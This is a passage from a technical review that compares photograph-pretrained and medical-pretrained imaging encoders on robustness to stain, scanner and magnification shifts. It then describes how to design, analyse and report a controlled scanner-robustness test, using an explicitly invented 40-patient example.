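Phikon's lead over the small ResNet-18 on new stain colours was 0.078. The lead fell by two thirds, to 0.025, when Phikon was compared with a transformer of the same architecture and size that was pretrained on photographs. The remaining difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

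Phikon did worse than the transformer pretrained on photographs when the magnification changed. Hua and Zhou's explanation is that pathology pretraining helps only with the kinds of variation its images contain. The ± figures are standard deviations, and Phikon's is so large that some of its probes probably ranked patients worse than chance. The training objectives may also differ, because Phikon learned without labels, while ImageNet-21k encoders usually learn from category labels.

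How Hua and Zhou trained the head mattered at least as much as the pretraining images. Using a small network trained on two differently stained copies of each image as the head raised Phikon's AUC on new stain colours from 0.879 to 0.923. They didn't try this head on the transformer pretrained on photographs, so that model might have gained as much.

They also tested fully fine-tuned ResNet-18 networks on 150 patients from other institutions, where AUC fell to between 0.50 and 0.58. They think magnification was the main cause of the drop. Because they did not test the frozen transformers on these patients, the comparison between pretraining on photographs and pretraining on pathology images is based on simulated stains and one change of magnification.

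*Medical Foundation Model Features as Perceptual Loss for Brain MRI Contrast Dose* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of image synthesis, tests embedding stability more directly. It compares two versions of the same network, ResNet50, one trained on ImageNet photographs and the other on RadImageNet's CT, MRI and ultrasound images. The training sets are similar in size, with about 1.28 million labelled images in the usual version of ImageNet and 1.35 million in RadImageNet. The study measures the cosine similarity between the embeddings of knee MRI and ultrasound images before and after the images are altered. A value of 1 means no drift.

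| Change to the image | ResNet50, photographs | ResNet50, medical | BrainIAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness × 0.8 | 0.988 | 0.955 | 1.000 |
| Brightness × 1.2 | 0.994 | 0.973 | 1.000 |
| Bias field | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| Noise | 0.831 | 0.971 | 0.997 |
| Contrast | 0.981 | 0.920 | 0.998 |

Medical training made the embedding much more stable under noise but less stable under the other four changes. The averages over all five changes are almost equal (0.958 and 0.963), so an overall score would have hidden this difference. One possible explanation is that exposure varies greatly among photographs without changing what they show, while brightness in a CT scan measures how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays. Training on scans may therefore teach a network to preserve brightness information.

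There is no baseline for judging these similarities, because the study doesn't report how far apart the encoders place different patients. The medical version had a higher AUC for two kinds of knee injury (0.955 against 0.889, and 0.940 against 0.865) and a slightly higher one for breast lesions. It did worse on thyroid nodules (0.684 against 0.752), though both figures varied a lot between folds.

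### Chest X-rays

The case for medical pretraining looks stronger on chest X-rays when accuracy is measured on images like those used for training. Li, Merkow and colleagues (2025), in *From Embeddings to Accuracy*, used 8,842 X-rays to train classifiers for tubes, rib fractures and other findings. The best classifier on embeddings from DenseNet121, a network trained on photographs, had an average AUC of 0.818. The best average was 0.911 with RAD-DINO and 0.938 with MedImageInsight, which was trained on many kinds of medical image. But Med-Flamingo, also a medical model, reached only 0.775 at best. All the images came from one dataset, so the study did not test how the classifiers would perform at a new hospital. DenseNet121 is also a much older design than the encoders that outperformed it.

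Such an advantage can be narrow. RAD-DINO, which was trained on chest X-rays, did far better on them than an encoder trained on photographs, but it did worse than both DINOv2 and DINOv3 at recognising cancer on mammograms.

Encoders trained on photographs may also discard which side of the body a finding is on, which doctors need to know. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell whether a finding was on the left or right side of the chest. The AUC was 0.90 to 0.92 with RAD-DINO, TorchXRayVision, MedGemma and BiomedCLIP, but only 0.63 to 0.69 with four encoders trained on photographs. A mirrored photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so training on photographs does little to make an encoder record the side. A robustness test based only on whether a finding is present would miss this weakness.

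### Why most comparisons are confounded

Public encoders trained on photographs usually differ from public medical encoders in more than their training images. The standard large version of DINOv2 has 307 million parameters and was trained on 142 million images, while RAD-DINO has 86 million parameters. If DINOv2 performs better in a comparison, its size could be the reason.

Medical and natural-image encoders also often differ in whether they were trained with text. In the mammography benchmark, encoders trained with text averaged 0.651 on cancer and those trained without it averaged 0.601. All the encoders trained with text also had medical training, and neither photographic encoder was trained with text, so MaMA and DINOv3 differ in both their training images and their use of text.

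The label "medical" can be wrong. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues note that the image encoder in LLaVA-Med has the weights of a CLIP encoder, which is photographic. *Raptor* (2025), a method that builds embeddings of 3D scans from 2D encoders, had an AUC of 0.870 with CLIP and 0.869 with LLaVA-Med. This comparison was probably between two versions of one photographic network, so the similar scores are not good evidence that medical training adds nothing. *Raptor* also tested SAM (0.850), its medical version MedSAM (0.872) and DINOv2-L, which had the highest AUC of the five encoders (0.907).

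Many medical encoders also begin with weights learned from photographs, so they are trained on photographs first and medical images second. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging* (2024) compared ImageNet weights with random weights as the starting point for self-supervised training on medical images. Starting from ImageNet weights improved average accuracy on every dataset, for instance from 80% to 88% on blood cells.

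Input size and intensity scaling can change a model's results even when its weights stay the same. A larger input raised DinoBloom-L's score on blood cells, and swapping the brightness scaling of two brain MRI encoders changed how well their probes transferred. Scaling also helps to explain BrainIAC's near-perfect stability in the tests by Fang and colleagues. If the software subtracts an image's mean brightness and divides by the standard deviation, a pixel of 100 in an image with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 20 becomes 1. If the whole image is 20% darker, the pixel is 80, the mean is 64 and the standard deviation is 16, so the pixel still becomes 1. The network receives the same image both times, so the test measures the effect of the scaling software, not the network's own stability. For that reason, Fang and colleagues left this measure out when choosing an encoder. BrainIAC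 had the lowest AUC of the five encoders on all four of their diagnostic tasks.

Overlap between pretraining and test data usually favours the medical encoder. MaMA, GLAM, Mammo-FM and VersaMammo were trained partly on EMBED, which was also a test set for BI-RADS and cancer. Nguyen and colleagues excluded one part of the RSNA data because it overlaps with EMBED, but warn that exposure may still have some effect.

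A photographic encoder can help to estimate that effect. Midnight-12k, trained only on TCGA slides, was far ahead of the other encoders on TCGA. Grisi and colleagues compared each encoder's results on TCGA cases of oesophageal tissue with its results on similar cases from elsewhere. For every patch, they divided the distance to different tissue from the same hospital by the distance to the same tissue from other hospitals, so a higher ratio is better. Midnight-12k's typical ratio was 2.5 times as high on the TCGA cases, but the ratio was also 1.21 times as high for DINOv2-B, a photographic encoder not trained on TCGA. Some of the improvement must therefore come from easier cases. The ratio rose by a median factor of 1.36 for the nine encoders exposed to TCGA and 1.26 for the rest, so exposure alone usually made little difference.

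When the pretraining images are public, researchers can also check directly whether they overlap with the test images. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) finds the nearest pretraining image to each test image and flags pairs closer than a threshold. In control tests, the method flagged none of 2,000 paintings and no everyday photographs. These controls show that the method doesn't flag everything, but a flagged pair isn't always a copied image, because two people's chest X-rays can look nearly identical.

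### Separating the objective from the data

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues dealt with several of these problems by training their own networks. Their study covers 25 public models (18 image encoders and seven text encoders) and 101 networks trained under controlled conditions. In the main experiment, they used the same 121,135 chest X-rays, the same DINOv3 starting weights and 20,000 training steps for each of five objectives. They trained two network sizes with three random seeds each.

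The study measures agreement between two encoders as the share of an image's nearest neighbours they have in common. Among the smaller networks, encoders that differed only in random seed shared 41% of neighbours under masked reconstruction, 57% under self-distillation, 61% under contrastive learning on images and 65% under contrastive learning on images and reports. Those trained on diagnostic labels shared only 6%.

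Changing the training patients had a smaller effect than changing the seed. Two contrastive encoders trained on different patients with the same seed shared 78% of neighbours, while two trained on the same patients with different seeds shared 59%. All the patients came from one hospital, so the experiment doesn't show how images from another hospital would affect the overlap.

The pretraining objective also affected accuracy. With the same X-rays, average AUC for 14 findings was 0.734 after contrastive learning on images alone and 0.825 after contrastive learning on images and reports. This difference of 0.091 exceeds the largest gap between the photographic and general radiology groups in the mammography benchmark, which was 0.067. The tasks differ, but changing the objective or adding text could produce or hide a gap of that size.

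Agreement between two encoders doesn't show that either is robust, because both could be grouping X-rays by scanner. Across the 18 public image encoders, linear classifiers identified the scanner's manufacturer with an average accuracy of 86%, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common manufacturer. The study has no controlled network trained only on photographs. But after training on X-rays, the smaller networks shared only 3% to 15% of neighbours with the photograph-trained DINOv3 weights they started from.

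*The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) has the opposite emphasis. It compares starting weights for one architecture, ConvNeXt, when noise is added during training on chest X-rays to protect patients' privacy.

| | Photographs | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | tested | tested |
| Trained without labels | tested (DINOv3) | no public model available |

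The study did not test pretraining on chest X-rays without labels, so it is unclear whether the X-rays would help as much without them. The labels used in the X-ray pretraining probably also resembled those in the final tasks, which would make the effect of the images look larger. The study measured accuracy but not embedding stability.

### Domain or breadth

One position is that an encoder learns from examples what to ignore, so it must be trained on medical variation. Supporting evidence includes Phikon's small lead on new stain colours, the medical ResNet50's stability under noise, and the weakness of encoders trained on photographs at telling left from right. The strongest results on mammograms also came from encoders trained on mammograms, although training with text may explain much of their advantage.

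The other position is that having varied training images matters more than having medical ones. DINOv3 did worse on two of three mammography tasks after further training on a single collection. On brain MRI, 3DINO and SAM-Med3D, which were trained on scans of many organs, transferred to new datasets better than two encoders trained mainly on brain scans. DINOv2-B did well on blood-cell images from new laboratories. But variety isn't sufficient, since VersaMammo was trained on three mammography collections and was still among the weakest encoders on the BI-RADS and cancer tasks.

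The two positions are more compatible than they seem. Phikon was robust to new colours but not to a new magnification, which suggests that variety in pretraining data helps most when it is in the property that will change. A million slides from one laboratory may prepare an encoder less well for new stains than ten thousand from fifty laboratories. Photographs vary widely in exposure and scale, which may be why encoders pretrained on them are robust to changes in those properties. On present evidence, pretraining on photographs does not make an encoder generally less robust. If a medical encoder can't outperform DINOv3 on data from new hospitals, its medical training has not been shown to be worth the cost.

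### A fair comparison

A fair test would train the same architecture from random weights on photographs, on medical images from a single hospital, and on medical images from many hospitals, keeping the objective, number of images and number of steps the same. If medical content matters most, both medical encoders should beat the photographic one. If variety in the images matters most, the many-hospital encoder should beat the single-hospital one, and the photographic encoder might also beat the single-hospital one.

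All the encoders need the same input size and intensity scaling, and none should train on images from the test hospitals. Choosing the image alterations for training is harder, because random colour changes suit photographs and stained slides but do nothing for greyscale scans. It therefore makes sense to run the comparison once with identical alterations and once with alterations chosen for each kind of image.

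Each set of images also needs several encoders, pretrained with different random seeds. Suppose three encoders pretrained on photographs have transfer scores of 0.60, 0.62 and 0.64, and three pretrained on medical images have 0.61, 0.63 and 0.65. A researcher who trained only one of each could find medical pretraining ahead by as much as 0.05 or behind by as much as 0.03, although the average difference is 0.01 in its favor.

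An untrained copy of the network gives a baseline for measuring what pretraining adds. If it scored 0.60 on the same test, either kind of pretraining would have added only 0.02 or 0.03. This baseline can be well above chance. In the study by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, a random network shared 3.6% of its neighbours on chest X-rays with the public encoders, nine times the 0.4% expected by chance. The public encoders shared 9.1% with each other.

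Parts of this design already exist. Assefa and colleagues held everything but voxel geometry constant in their three Med3DINO encoders, but those encoders take 3D volumes, so photographs can't directly replace their training data. The controlled networks of Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues are closer to what is needed. Training the same small networks from random weights, once on 121,135 photographs and once on as many X-rays, would provide the missing comparison for the objectives that use only images. Matched scans from two machines could then show which networks' embeddings change with the scanner.

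## Designing a controlled test, step by step

A controlled test needs a more specific claim than "this encoder is robust." For example, a hospital that plans to replace a scanner could test the claim that a linear probe trained on scans from scanner A will lose no more than 5 percentage points of accuracy on scans from scanners B and C, without any retraining. This claim specifies the scanner change, the measure and the largest acceptable loss, which together determine what images and how many patients the test needs.

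### Writing the claim as a specification

Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, propose a robustness specification for each task that lists the changes that matter most and links possible causes of image degradation to the performance measure that needs protection. Their example for a program that drafts MRI reports covers the top four scanner vendors, changes in acquisition mode, contrast and resolution, and common artifacts. It also allows the program to refuse images of very poor quality.

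Xian and colleagues examined more than 50 biomedical foundation models, and about 31% of them came with no robustness test. For another third, the evidence of robustness was consistent performance across several datasets. This evidence is weak because the relationships between the datasets are generally unknown.

A specification should include only changes that happen in practice. Many robustness tests in machine learning allow any change up to a fixed distance from the original image, but that distance is a poor guide to harm. In a scan of 96 × 96 × 96 voxels with brightness from 0 to 1, brightening every voxel by 0.01 changes the image by a Euclidean distance of √884,736 × 0.01, or about 9.4. Erasing a lesion of 4 × 4 × 4 voxels that is 0.5 brighter than its surroundings changes it by √64 × 0.5 = 4. A limit of 5 would therefore allow a test to erase the lesion but rule out the harmless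 brightening.

Each expected change needs its own entry. On PLISM, Li and colleagues found that every encoder was less robust to a new stain than to a new scanner, so a single average would have hidden the weaker result.

### Matching the images to the claim

Simulation works well for testing a claim about one setting that software can imitate, such as slice spacing. Testing a claim about replacing a scanner requires scanning the same subjects on both machines. Pooled hospital data can show whether an encoder works across existing hospitals, but not why it fails at one of them.

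Pairing also makes small effects easier to see. When *SCORPION* plotted all its patches together, patches from different scanners overlapped so much that the scanners seemed similar. The differences became clear when it plotted how far each patch had moved from the same patch's image from a reference scanner.

*EXPOSE* (2026) uses prostate tissue to vary several conditions separately. Two scanners each provided 8,141 images of the same tissue spots. Other slices of the same tissue core are 1 or 10 micrometres thick instead of 2.5, or spent 40 minutes in haematoxylin instead of 4. Some effects still can't be separated, because the second scanner also used twice the magnification and every change of thickness or staining time involves a different slice. A second slice with standard thickness and staining would show how much the difference in tissue alone contributes.

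### Fixing the preprocessing, layer and pooling

A simulated artifact should enter the image before the encoder's own preprocessing, as a real one would in a hospital. Mielcarz and colleagues corrupted one common version of each scan, then ran the clean and corrupted copies through the same software for each encoder. Adding noise afterwards could have made the comparison unfair, because noise of 0.1 is 10% of the brightness range for an encoder that expects values from 0 to 1 but 5% for one that expects −1 to 1.

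The crop also affects the results. When Assefa and colleagues matched organs between CT and MRI scans with surrounding tissue in the crop, Med3DINO-SA succeeded 60.5% of the time and Med3DINO-REL 44.5%. With everything outside the organ set to zero, the figures fell to 31.8% and 27.9%, so most of Med3DINO-SA's lead depended on the surrounding tissue.

No layer is a safe default. In Rahbar's study, the middle layer predicted age best, whereas H-Optimus-0 matched tissue across scanners well only in its last few layers. The simplest choice is the layer that the finished tool will use. Otherwise, researchers can choose a layer using data from patients excluded from the final test.

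Pooling, the step that turns an encoder's patch vectors into one embedding, can change a result just as much. On the TotalSegmentator-MR scans, Med3DINO-ISO's semantic transfer was 59% with the class token and 78% with the average of the patch vectors. Averaging also narrowed its gap behind Med3DINO-REL from 18 points to 4. But on kidney CT, averaging lowered Med3DINO-SA's transfer from 58% to 49%.

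Studies of the same encoder don't always use the same vector as its embedding. For BrainIAC, Mielcarz and colleagues used the class token, while Assefa and colleagues used the first patch vector. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* concatenated the class token and the patch average for every encoder when calculating the robustness index, but only for Virchow2 on HEST and Patho-Bench. For the other nine encoders, the robustness index and the accuracy scores on those two benchmarks therefore come from different embeddings.

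Joining two vectors can also give one of them nearly all the weight. If the class token has length 10 and the patch average has length 2, the cosine similarity of the joined vectors is

(100 × class-token similarity + 4 × patch-average similarity) / 104

The patch average then contributes less than 4%. Scaling both parts to length 1 before joining them gives them equal weight.

### Choosing the measures

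A test needs at least one measure of stability and one of retained content, because a stable embedding may contain little useful information. With paired images, drift is a natural measure of stability if the study also measures drift between repeat scans and between patients. Debiased CKA or same-subject retrieval can then show whether the embeddings preserve the relations among patients.

To measure content, the semantic transfer test should use a label close to the task that the claim is about. The results should include the probe's accuracy on the original scanner alongside its transfer accuracy.

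A single reliability score can mix scanner effects with ordinary noise. *Reproducibility of diffusion, shape, and connectivity metrics across scanners* points out that one common form of the intraclass correlation, ICC(1,1), puts all variation within a person into one term. A low value therefore doesn't show whether the scanner is responsible.

Plots can't replace these measures. In a study by Carloni and colleagues, one encoder, UNI, seemed free of scanner bias on a UMAP plot but not in the numerical results.

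### Counting patients instead of images

*Different Models, Shared Failures* (2026), an audit of frozen encoders, evaluated 977 heart MRI slices that came from only 50 patients. Slices from one patient resemble each other, so they carry less information than slices from 977 people. If each patient supplies *m* slices and the results within a patient have correlation *ρ*, then *n* slices are worth about

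*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With 19.5 slices per patient and a correlation of 0.5, the 977 slices are worth about 95. The audit's confidence intervals were narrower when it treated the slices as independent, which would have made the results look more certain than they were.

The usual remedy is to bootstrap over patients. *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) draws patients at random with replacement, keeps every image of each patient drawn and recalculates the score. It repeats this 2,000 times and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the scores as the ends of the interval. *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments* uses the same approach, on the grounds that patients are sampled at random but the lesions within a patient are not.

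In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) compared ways of calculating confidence intervals on 24 segmentation and classification tasks. The percentile method was the most dependable across settings. A popular refinement called BCa did well for averages but failed for medians, where its intervals became less reliable as the number of cases grew. This matters here because a few scans with extreme drift may lead a researcher to report the median.

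Training and test sets must also be separated by patient. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns that slices from one scan, or tiles from one slide, can end up in both sets if researchers split the data after cutting up the images. In a paired study, all of a patient's scans from every device belong in the same set.

If the claim concerns new scanners, the test must hold out whole scanners or sites. *The IQ-Motion Confound in Multi-Site Autism fMRI May Be Inflated* (2026) used IQ to predict head movement in scans from 19 sites. *R*² was positive with random splits but negative at all 19 sites when each was held out in turn. A negative *R*² means the predictions were worse than a simple baseline. Part of the failure may come from differences in average movement between sites, which a random split conceals.

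Repeated splits, such as the 50 that Rahbar used, don't replace the bootstrap, because they add no patients.

The scanners in a test are also a sample, usually a very small one. A bootstrap can resample them along with the patients, but with three scanners, one draw in nine picks the same scanner three times and leaves no other scanner to compare it with. Reporting results for every pair of scanners and limiting the claim to those machines is more informative. Two scanners of the same model also tell us less about how scanners vary than two of different models. *Different Models, Shared Failures* applied similar reasoning to encoders, resampling two sizes of DINOv2 as one group because they came from the same release.

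Testing many encoders, scanners and measures makes chance differences likely. The Bonferroni correction limits these by dividing the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Assefa and colleagues corrected for the three comparisons between their Med3DINO encoders, separately for each dataset and measure. Five datasets and three measures make 15 groups of comparisons, each with up to a 5% chance of containing a false difference. On average, up to 0.75 out of the 15 groups would contain one. Naming a main comparison in advance avoids having to choose among the results afterwards.

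To support a claim that an encoder is robust, a study needs a confidence interval that excludes any fall in accuracy larger than the stated limit. Finding no significant fall is not enough, because a small study can miss a large one. Rahbar used a related method, two one-sided tests, to show that the site scores of pretrained and untrained encoders were within 0.05 of each other.

### Checking for overlap with the pretraining data

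If developers pretrained an encoder on images from scanner A but not scanner B, a drop in accuracy on B may partly reflect the encoder's earlier exposure to A's images. The first check is to compare the names of the test datasets with the list of pretraining datasets, including those used to train any model that supplied the encoder's starting weights or acted as its teacher.

Assefa and colleagues publish such a list for Med3DINO. Three of the five datasets in their slice-spacing test were in the pretraining data, but KiTS23 and TotalSegmentator-MR were not. The three Med3DINO encoders were pretrained on the same data, so this overlap can't explain the differences between them, but it could still give them an advantage over other developers' encoders.

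Datasets with different names can contain the same images. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examined contamination in public brain tumour MRI datasets, which take much of their data from one original collection. The paper provides lists of affected files and data splits with the duplicates removed.

Hospitals shared between the training and test data matter as well as shared patients. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) compared the training data of pathology models with test sets drawn from TCGA. Institution overlap was always higher than case overlap, and it remained where removing shared cases seemed to have worked. This overlap is especially important in a test of acquisition shift because the encoder may already have been trained on slides with the same laboratory's stain and scanner.

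A search for near-duplicates can find copies that the records miss, but a person should inspect the matches. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* treats these matches as circumstantial evidence, not proof, that a model trained on the image. If the records are too incomplete to tell, *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* recommends reporting the provenance as uncertain instead of reporting contamination. Scans made after the encoder's release cannot be among its training images, but they may still come from the same hospitals.

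### An invented example with 40 patients and three scanners

All the numbers in this example are invented. A hospital scans 40 patients on scanners A, B and C, and scans each of them a second time on A after they have got up and lain down again. A frozen encoder gives these average cosine drifts:

- 0.02 between repeat scans of one patient on A
- 0.08 between scans of one patient on different scanners
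- 0.30 between different patients on the same scanner

Repeat noise contributes to all three figures, so the hospital subtracts it before comparing the scanner effect with the differences between patients:

(0.08 − 0.02) / (0.30 − 0.02) = 0.06 / 0.28 ≈ 21%

Changing the scanner therefore adds about 21% as much drift as changing the patient does. Subtraction makes sense because the cosine drift between embeddings of length 1 is half their squared distance, and the squared distances from independent sources of variation add up.

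The average may hide one unusual scanner. Drifts of 0.03 between A and B, 0.10 between A and C, and 0.11 between B and C also average 0.08. The corresponding percentages are 4%, 29% and 32%. Both of the larger drifts involve C, so C is the scanner to investigate.

Scanner C might be noisier than scanner A. The noise to subtract for a pair of scanners is the average of the drift between repeat scans on each one. If repeats drifted by 0.02 on A and would have drifted by 0.10 on C, the noise is 0.06, and the scanner effect falls from 0.08 to 0.04. Detecting this requires repeat scans on C as well as A. *Relationships between Head Circumference, Brain Volume and Cognition in Children* used a better design, in which eight adults had two scans at each of four sites. Their measured brain volume varied by 1.5% within a person across scanners and by 7.7% between people.

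The time between repeat scans also matters. In *Reproducibility of the Structural Brain Connectome Derived from Diffusion Tensor Imaging*, 20 people had two sessions on one scanner, an average of 126 days apart. If repeats are months apart but scans on different machines are only days apart, the differences between repeats may include brain changes that the comparison between scanners does not. Subtracting those differences would then remove too much from the measured scanner effect.

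The hospital can also check how much of the scanner effect is an offset shared by all patients. If half the squared distance between the scanners' mean embeddings averages 0.05, then only about 0.01 of the 0.06 scanner effect varies from patient to patient, and subtracting each scanner's mean would remove most of the effect.

To put an interval around the 21%, the hospital bootstraps the 40 patients, keeping each patient's scans together, and repeats the calculation on each resample. When a resample includes a patient twice, the hospital must not count the two copies as different patients, because the drift between them is zero.

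The 21% does not show whether the change matters for a diagnosis. Suppose the hospital trains a probe on other patients' scans from A to recognise a disease that 20 of the 40 patients have. The next table shows how the probe's results would change the interpretation of the 21%.

| Correct on A | Correct on C | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 34 of 40 | 33 of 40 | The drift mostly misses the directions this probe uses |
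| 34 of 40 | 24 of 40 | The change of scanner probably harms this probe |
| 21 of 40 | 21 of 40 | The probe barely works on A, so the test says little about transfer |

In the second row, suppose the encoder was correct only on A for 12 patients and only on C for two. A sign test on these 14 patients gives *p* = 0.013, which is below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.025 for one encoder tested on B and C. If the hospital had tested three encoders, the threshold would be 0.0083 and the same result would not be significant.

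Forty patients are too few to support the hospital's claim, although the first row looks reassuring. If the model were correct only on A for three patients and only on C for two, the 90% interval would run from a gain of about 7 points to a loss of about 12, well beyond the 5-point limit. With the same rate of disagreement and no true difference between the scanners, the hospital would need about 310 patients for an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point loss.

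Measuring accuracy takes many patients because each one provides only a right or wrong answer. André and colleagues found that getting a confidence interval 0.1 wide typically takes about 250 cases for classification and 50 for segmentation. Comparing continuous measurements of the same people can take far fewer. *Lifespan Volume Trajectories From Non–harmonized T1–Weighted MRI Do Not Differ* calculated that three to ten volunteers, each scanned on three scanners, were enough to detect differences in brain volumes between the scanners, some as small as 2%. The 40 patients may therefore be enough to measure drift but not to show that a diagnostic tool is safe to keep using.

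Comparing the pretrained encoder with an untrained copy shows what pretraining contributed. Suppose the untrained copy's three drifts are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.011. Its drift across scanners is a twentieth of the pretrained encoder's, but its relative scanner effect is 0.003/0.010, or 30%, which is higher than the pretrained encoder's. Pretraining has therefore made the scanner less prominent compared with the patients. If the untrained copy's drift across scanners were 0.002 instead, its relative scanner effect would be 10%, and pretraining would have made the scanner more prominent.

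The untrained encoder is also a control for the probe. If it matches the pretrained encoder's scores of 34 patients right on A and 33 on C, pretraining has shown no benefit on this task, even though the transfer is good. If it gets 21 right on both, the pretrained encoder's higher scores are evidence that pretraining made the disease easier to recognise on both scanners.

### What to report

| Item | Claim it supports |
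|---|---|
| Expected changes, main measure and acceptable loss, written in advance | The test could have failed |
| Preprocessing, layer and pooling | The result applies to this particular embedding |
| Drift for repeats, for each pair of scanners and between patients | Changing these scanners moves the embedding by more than noise, and by this much compared with changing the patient |
| Debiased CKA or same-subject retrieval | The relations among patients survive the change |
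| Probe accuracy on the original scanner | The embedding contains the information the task needs |
| Transfer accuracy, with an interval for the loss | This probe still works on these scanners |
| The same scores for an untrained encoder and the raw image | Pretraining made a difference |
| Number of patients, with intervals from resampling patients | The result is likely to hold for similar patients |
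| Number and models of scanners, with results for each | The result extends to other scanners, if the sample is large and varied enough |
| Number of comparisons and the correction used | The differences are unlikely to be due to chance |
| Overlap in datasets, patients and hospitals, including unresolved cases | The test images were new to the encoder |
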